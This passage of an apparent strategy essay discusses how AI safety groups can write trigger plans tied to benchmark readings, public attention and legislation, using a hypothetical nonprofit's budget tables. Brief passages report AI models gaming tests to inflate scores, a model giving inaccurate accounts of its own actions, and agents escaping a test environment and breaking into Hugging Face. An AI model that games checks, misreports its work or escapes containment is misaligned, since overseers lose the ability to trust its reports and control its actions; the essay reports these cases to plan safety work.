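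The question also doesn't measure salience, which is how much attention people give an issue compared with other issues. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is worrying and never think about it when voting. The question doesn't mention extinction either, so people may have been thinking of job losses or fake videos.

By August 2026, AI had drawn enough public attention to worry politicians, though mainly because of the data centres companies were building for it. Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) reports that the Senate Republicans' campaign organisation had privately warned AI companies that anger about data centres threatened a seat in Ohio. Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates three questions about AI, and many avoided a clear answer. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, expected many of them to wait until after the November midterm elections.

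A moratorium on data centres might slow AI progress, but voters who want one because of electricity prices may be satisfied with cheaper electricity. A safety group that counted their anger as support for its own proposals would overestimate its chances.

Attention after Coxon's resignation lasted long enough to overlap with official action. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, covered the resignation in its *AI Safety Newsletter* on 15 September. The next two issues led with a new dialogue between the United States and China and an accord between six AI companies and the White House. In a post this autumn, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. But the accord is voluntary, and two or three months is too short a time to tell a lasting change from the early part of Downs's cycle.

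Binding federal rules are a harder test. One AI bill before Congress this year would require frontier developers to have outside auditors judge whether they are doing enough about catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes its audit provisions as stronger than those in a law Illinois recently passed. But the draft gave nobody the power to make a company follow the auditors' advice, and even this version may not pass.

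### When attention is the right trigger

Public attention is a sound trigger for advocacy because it changes what advocacy can achieve. The same treaty has a better chance when a senator is already asking about extinction. Attention can also affect access to officials, which is normally unequal. In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. A focusing event can make officials seek out people they would otherwise not meet.

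The same essay argues that extra effort in AI governance now does more good through advocacy than through research. It says that the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model created a brief opportunity, but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks at the time. A participant in the discussion that followed pointed out that in a crisis, officials adopt plans already backed by people they trust. This is a reason to build relationships before public attention arrives, and also to continue research, since somebody has to write the plans.

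So a group should use public attention to decide when to press its case, but start preparing well before that attention arrives. MIRI wasn't ready in 2023, when it had arguments but few communications staff, no book and no draft treaty. Its slow preparation was still useful because new opportunities came in 2026, but another group can't rely on that happening. If the next burst of attention comes after AI has caused a disaster, or after a company has automated its research, there may be little left to influence.

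Public attention is a poor trigger for changing technical research. Whether a method for supervising AI will work depends on how developers build their models and how soon those models become dangerous, and public concern measures neither. A research group that had waited for the Pew figures to move after August 2023 would not have adjusted when models that reason step by step arrived.

Public attention can still matter to research indirectly, by making a slowdown more likely. After the news that shortened her timeline, the funder put the chance of very capable AI within six years at 80%, which made doctoral training worth 0.6 and policy work 0.8. If public pressure created a 25% chance of a slowdown that would cut the 80% to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 70%. Training would then be worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, again more than policy work. This would hold for any chance of a slowdown above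 about 17%.

But the same pressure should make her policy work more effective. If officials became twice as likely to adopt the rules, policy work would be worth 1.6 and she should still prefer it. Her choice would then depend on how much attention helps each programme, which she can't learn by counting headlines.

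## How would a safety group write its own trigger plan?

Few safety groups or funders seem to have published a plan for changing their own work in response to observed AI progress, though some may keep such plans private. The closest public documents give a threshold or a list of assumptions, but usually leave out who decides, how long the response takes and what would reverse it.

### The nearest published examples

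In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published three of the beliefs behind its grants. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, also stated how much each belief would have to change to significantly alter the fund's thinking.

| Belief | Probability held | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
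| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI comes by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its views past a threshold, and said the answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. It rewarded only large changes because they would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its work. It also arranged for outside forecasters to award a smaller prize if they thought the fund had wrongly refused to change its mind.

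These thresholds required more evidence for early AGI than for late AGI. Moving from 20% to 45% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, compared with 2.3 for moving from 20% to 10%. But they applied to the fund's own opinion, which outsiders can't check, and the fund never said what it would do after crossing one. Within weeks FTX was bankrupt and the fund's staff had resigned. The table had left out the plan's most vulnerable assumption, that the fund would have money.

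In 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a contest with $225,000 in prizes. It noted that the probabilities in a forecast could shift in ways that mattered for strategy even if the central estimate stayed the same. For example, a group that runs two-year training courses cares about the chance of very capable AI within two or three years, and that chance can double while the median date doesn't change.

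OpenAI wrote a trigger into its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter gives a threshold and a response, but doesn't say who estimates the chance or decides which rivals qualify. Some forecasters now think AGI before 2028 is about as likely as not, and OpenAI is still competing. It can say that no suitable rival is ahead, and nobody can prove otherwise.

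The clause may still be in force, since 80,000 Hours reports that it survived OpenAI's restructuring. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's new statement of principles, leaves it out. Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026).

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also defined AGI and set out a process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause. If he is right, two companies with a lot of money at stake preferred a fixed date to a capability trigger.

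Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* states its assumptions more clearly. It plans for an imaginary developer, Magma, which is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025 and expects that AI could readily automate AI research within three years. The deadline is explicit, so readers will know in early 2028 whether that assumption has failed.

### A hypothetical nonprofit and its assumptions

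Suppose a nonprofit with 20 staff and a $5 million annual budget adopts a trigger plan in January 2027. Its thresholds, costs and budget shifts are illustrative, but the measurements from outside sources are real.

| Programme | Annual budget | Staff | Load-bearing assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $2.5 million | 10 | Graduates can contribute before AI automates most AI research, and employers still want junior researchers |
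| Technical research | $1.67 million | 7 | Results from today's models will apply to later ones |
| Policy | $0.83 million | 3 | Chances to pass binding rules are rare enough for a small team to handle |

All three programmes also depend on continued donations. The group can't predict a donor's bankruptcy from AI benchmarks, so it keeps a $250,000 reserve.

The training assumption is the most vulnerable. Forty fellows begin a one-year course each September, and graduates usually need another year before they do useful research. Fellows who start in September 2027 will contribute from September 2029. The group puts a 30% chance on AI automating most AI research before then. That is inside its switching band, so it keeps the programme for now. If it accepted the latest AI Futures forecast, it should cut the next intake without waiting for a trigger.

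### Choosing the signposts

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a method that can help the group decide what to watch. Experts list milestones on the way to an event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. The best early warnings are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or ones that all later milestones depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people about what they know well. A machine-learning researcher's description of the limits of the methods they use every day is more reliable than their guess at a date for AGI. The method was a prototype, and Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated it with their own suggestions instead of convening a panel.

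For this nonprofit, the bottleneck is whether AI can finish research tasks without help. The group tracks OpenAI's figure for this alongside Epoch's Capabilities Index, so that it doesn't rely on OpenAI alone. It leaves out METR's time horizon for now, because METR changed its tasks in November and the group wants several readings from the new tasks first.

The group next sets a threshold on the index. It guesses that AI could automate most AI research at around 200 points, and it wants the full change finished by then. Publishing and deciding take two months, current fellows may need 12 more to finish, and new staff need two to become useful, so the change could take 16 months. Since the index has risen in a fairly straight line, the group can subtract the points it expects the index to gain in that time. At 15 points a year, that is 20 points, so the trigger is 180.

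If the pace doubled, the index would gain 40 points in those 16 months and the trigger would have to be 160, which the best models have already passed. METR has found almost that much acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the index. The group has to shorten the 16 months, because choosing a better trigger can't make up for the faster pace. This is one reason to cut the next intake before the evidence justifies a full change.

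| Signpost | Current value, date and source | Trigger | Response | Lead time | Person responsible | Condition for reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 167, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 172, 176 and 180 | Review, 15% shift and full change | 2 weeks, 3 months and 16 months | Research director | A correction puts the index back below the trigger |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on 4-to-8-hour research tasks | 35%, October 2026 (OpenAI) | 45%, 55% and 70% | As above | As above | Operations director | A correction, or a check on a fixed mix of tasks, puts the rate below the trigger |
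| Graduates in safety jobs within six months | 60%, autumn 2026 (invented survey by the group) | Below 40% | Review of whether employers still need junior researchers | 2 weeks | Operations director | Above 50% for the next cohort |
| Slower progress: the index's gain over 12 months | About 16 points a year, September 2026 (calculated from Epoch AI) | Below 8 points, while OpenAI's rate rises by less than 10 percentage points | Review, then move 10% of the budget to two-year fellowships | 11 months | Head of training | A gain of 12 points in any later 12 months |
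| Political opportunity: binding rules for frontier AI in Congress | Several proposals to slow frontier AI, November 2026 (Rodriguez) | A committee schedules a vote | Spend the reserve on two contract drafters | 1 month | Policy director | No further vote scheduled for six months |

The head of training doesn't judge the triggers that would shrink the training programme. Someone outside the group also checks each reading, for the same reasons that applied to Anthropic.

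The slower-progress trigger needs readings from both the index and OpenAI's internal figure. If companies hold back their best models, the index may flatten, but the internal figure should still go up.

The political trigger has to come early. Transformer warned that rules could come too late if legislators started work only after a model became dangerous and then took 24 months to finish. At its present pace, the index would gain 30 points in those 24 months. Three policy staff can't speed up Congress, but they can have draft text ready for a committee that is already working on legislation.

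### Matching the response to the evidence

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine that a single line could both prevent serious risk and persuade governments. A single threshold for a nonprofit has much the same flaw, because evidence clear enough to justify laying off staff will probably arrive too late for the new work to help.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for AI developers, avoids this by separating closer investigation from the main response. The developer starts with lighter tests. Once any condition on a list stops holding, it begins intensive tests for dangerous capabilities and adopts safeguards to match.

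The nonprofit uses three steps. Any signpost can prompt a review, and staff then have two weeks to write down what the reading means for each programme. The nonprofit moves 15% of the budget only if both the index and OpenAI's rate pass their middle triggers, and makes the full change only if both pass their highest ones. Two indicators count as independent only if different organisations measure them on different tasks, so a benchmark that already feeds into Epoch's index doesn't count as a second one. If OpenAI stops publishing, the nonprofit uses the survey of graduates instead until it finds something better.

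| Programme | Now | After the 15% shift | After the full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $2.5 million | $1.75 million | $0.5 million |
| Technical research | $1.67 million | $1.92 million | $2.5 million |
| Policy | $0.83 million | $1.33 million | $2 million |

The 15% shift cuts the next intake from 40 fellows to 28. The group spends the money on 12-month contracts, so it can restore the places a year later. After the full change, the only training the group offers is short courses for experienced people who could contribute within months. This would be hard to reverse because most of the training team would have left.

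METR's template also requires a committee to approve any change to a developer's practices at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer keeps a public record of earlier versions. The nonprofit applies the same rule to its thresholds. A director who dislikes a result can still propose a higher threshold, but it won't apply to results that have already come in.

### What to prepare now

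In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra advises doing work with inherently long lead times before the most intense period of AI progress begins. For the nonprofit, this mostly means removing causes of delay that have nothing to do with AI.

Grant terms matter most, because the group can't move $750,000 in three months if a donor has restricted that money to training, however good its signposts are. The group should ask donors now for permission to move up to 20% of a grant between programmes with 30 days' notice. Some will refuse, and the group then needs to know how much of its budget it can move.

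The group should also write job descriptions for the policy and research posts, agree rates with contractors, and tell applicants that the size of the September intake depends on the evidence. It should promise in writing to fund anyone who accepts a place until the course ends. The board should rehearse a decision using invented readings, since people can overlook an obvious option, as happened at ARIA.

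### Three futures

*Progress continues.* The index keeps rising by 15 points a year, and OpenAI's rate keeps rising by about three percentage points a month, as it did between March and October 2026. Both indicators prompt a review in January 2027. The index reaches 176 in April, and OpenAI's rate reaches 55% around the end of that month. The board therefore approves the 15% shift in May, before the group offers places on 1 June.

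The index reaches 180 in July, but OpenAI's rate doesn't reach 70% until September. The board approves the full change in November. The last fellows finish in September 2028 and the new staff are working well by November, just as the index reaches 200. By waiting for the second indicator, the group has used up its whole safety margin and spent $1.75 million on fellows who won't be ready until September 2029, ten months too late.

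*Progress stalls.* The index reaches 170 in January and stays there. None of the triggers for fast progress fires, and all 40 fellows start in September. In October 2027 the slower-progress trigger fires, because over the past year the index has gained only three points and OpenAI's rate has risen only three percentage points, to 38%. The group moves $500,000 from short research projects to two-year fellowships beginning in September 2028. It has taken nine months to notice the stall, but the delay does little harm because its existing plan suits slow progress. If the stall then ends, the longer fellowships will be a mistake, since those fellows won't finish until 2030.

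In a false alarm, a new model raises the index to 177 and OpenAI's rate to 58% in April. The group makes the 15% shift and cuts 12 fellowship places, leaving 28. In October, investigators find that the model had been exploiting faults in both sets of tests, and the corrected figures are 171 and 43%. This distorted both indicators even though they came from different organisations. The group restores the places for 2028, but it can't recover the 12 it cut. If 60% of those fellows would have gone into safety jobs, the field has lost about seven researchers. The policy and research work done in the meantime still has some value.

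The table compares the losses from three decisions the board could have made in May. It counts each lost training place at its cost, $62,500, and leaves out the disruption of dismissing staff.

| | Do nothing | Shift 15% | Make the full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | $2.5 million on training that comes too late | $1.75 million | None |
| False alarm | None | $0.75 million in lost places | $2 million |

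On these figures, the group should make the full change if the chance that the alarm is real is above 44% and do nothing if it is below that, so the 15% shift is never the best choice. But the group would cut its weakest applicants first, and if the last 12 places are worth only half their cost, the shift is best when the chance is between 33% and 42%. The shift also lets the group see a few more months of results before it dismisses people.

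### Would triggers written in 2020 have worked?

A group can test the wording of its plan by asking what it would have written several years ago and what would have happened since under that plan. The table does this for AI developers, comparing three triggers from *Retroactive if-then commitments* with the events of 2026.

| Trigger in the style of 2020 | What has happened | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|
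| A model seems deceptive or pretends to be aligned | GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done | OpenAI cancelled its release |
| A model breaks out of containment in a toy example | OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| A model shows some ability to act as an agent | OpenAI's agents complete research tasks lasting several hours | No pause, and companies sell the ability |

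Developers have met all three triggers, and in two cases a company eventually acted. But OpenAI did so only after a real break-in, long after a toy example would have met the trigger. No company has made the general pause that the post called for.

A critic could object that the 2020 wording didn't capture the danger people had in mind. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" could describe a program that books a train ticket, but whoever wrote the phrase probably feared something closer to a machine pursuing its own goals. Karnofsky has also come to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he expected. The post answers that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, so it hardly matters whether models truly met the triggers.

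That answer would have produced many false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, though he says it led OpenAI to release models in stages and learn from each. That conclusion suits him because it supports releasing models, but hardly anyone now thinks GPT-2 was dangerous. Stopping all development in 2019 would have delayed progress by years, and safety researchers would have learned very little about the systems that came later.

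A loosely worded trigger is better used to start a review. Another old list shows how uneven responses can be when nobody has agreed on what to do. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, written before ChatGPT, gave rough probabilities to events that might alarm AI researchers, including a $100 billion computing budget in a single year (20% for a valid alarm and 10% for a false one) and AI assistants that embezzle or threaten people (30%). Almost three years later, a commenter judged that several of the events had happened or nearly happened, but that the connection between warnings and responses seemed "pretty random". The main exception was the spring of 2023, when open letters and the resignation of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton drew far more attention to safety. This is one reader's impression, and the pauses after the break-ins of 2026 were less random.

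The nonprofit can guard against bad wording by writing next to each trigger the danger it is meant to signal. Beside 180 on the index, it might write that AI will soon do most AI research without help. If the index reaches 180 while OpenAI's agents still fail most of their longer tasks, staff can see that the score doesn't indicate that danger and hold off on the costly step. They should also write down an example that would not count, and reapprove every threshold each January, when they know more about what the tests measure.
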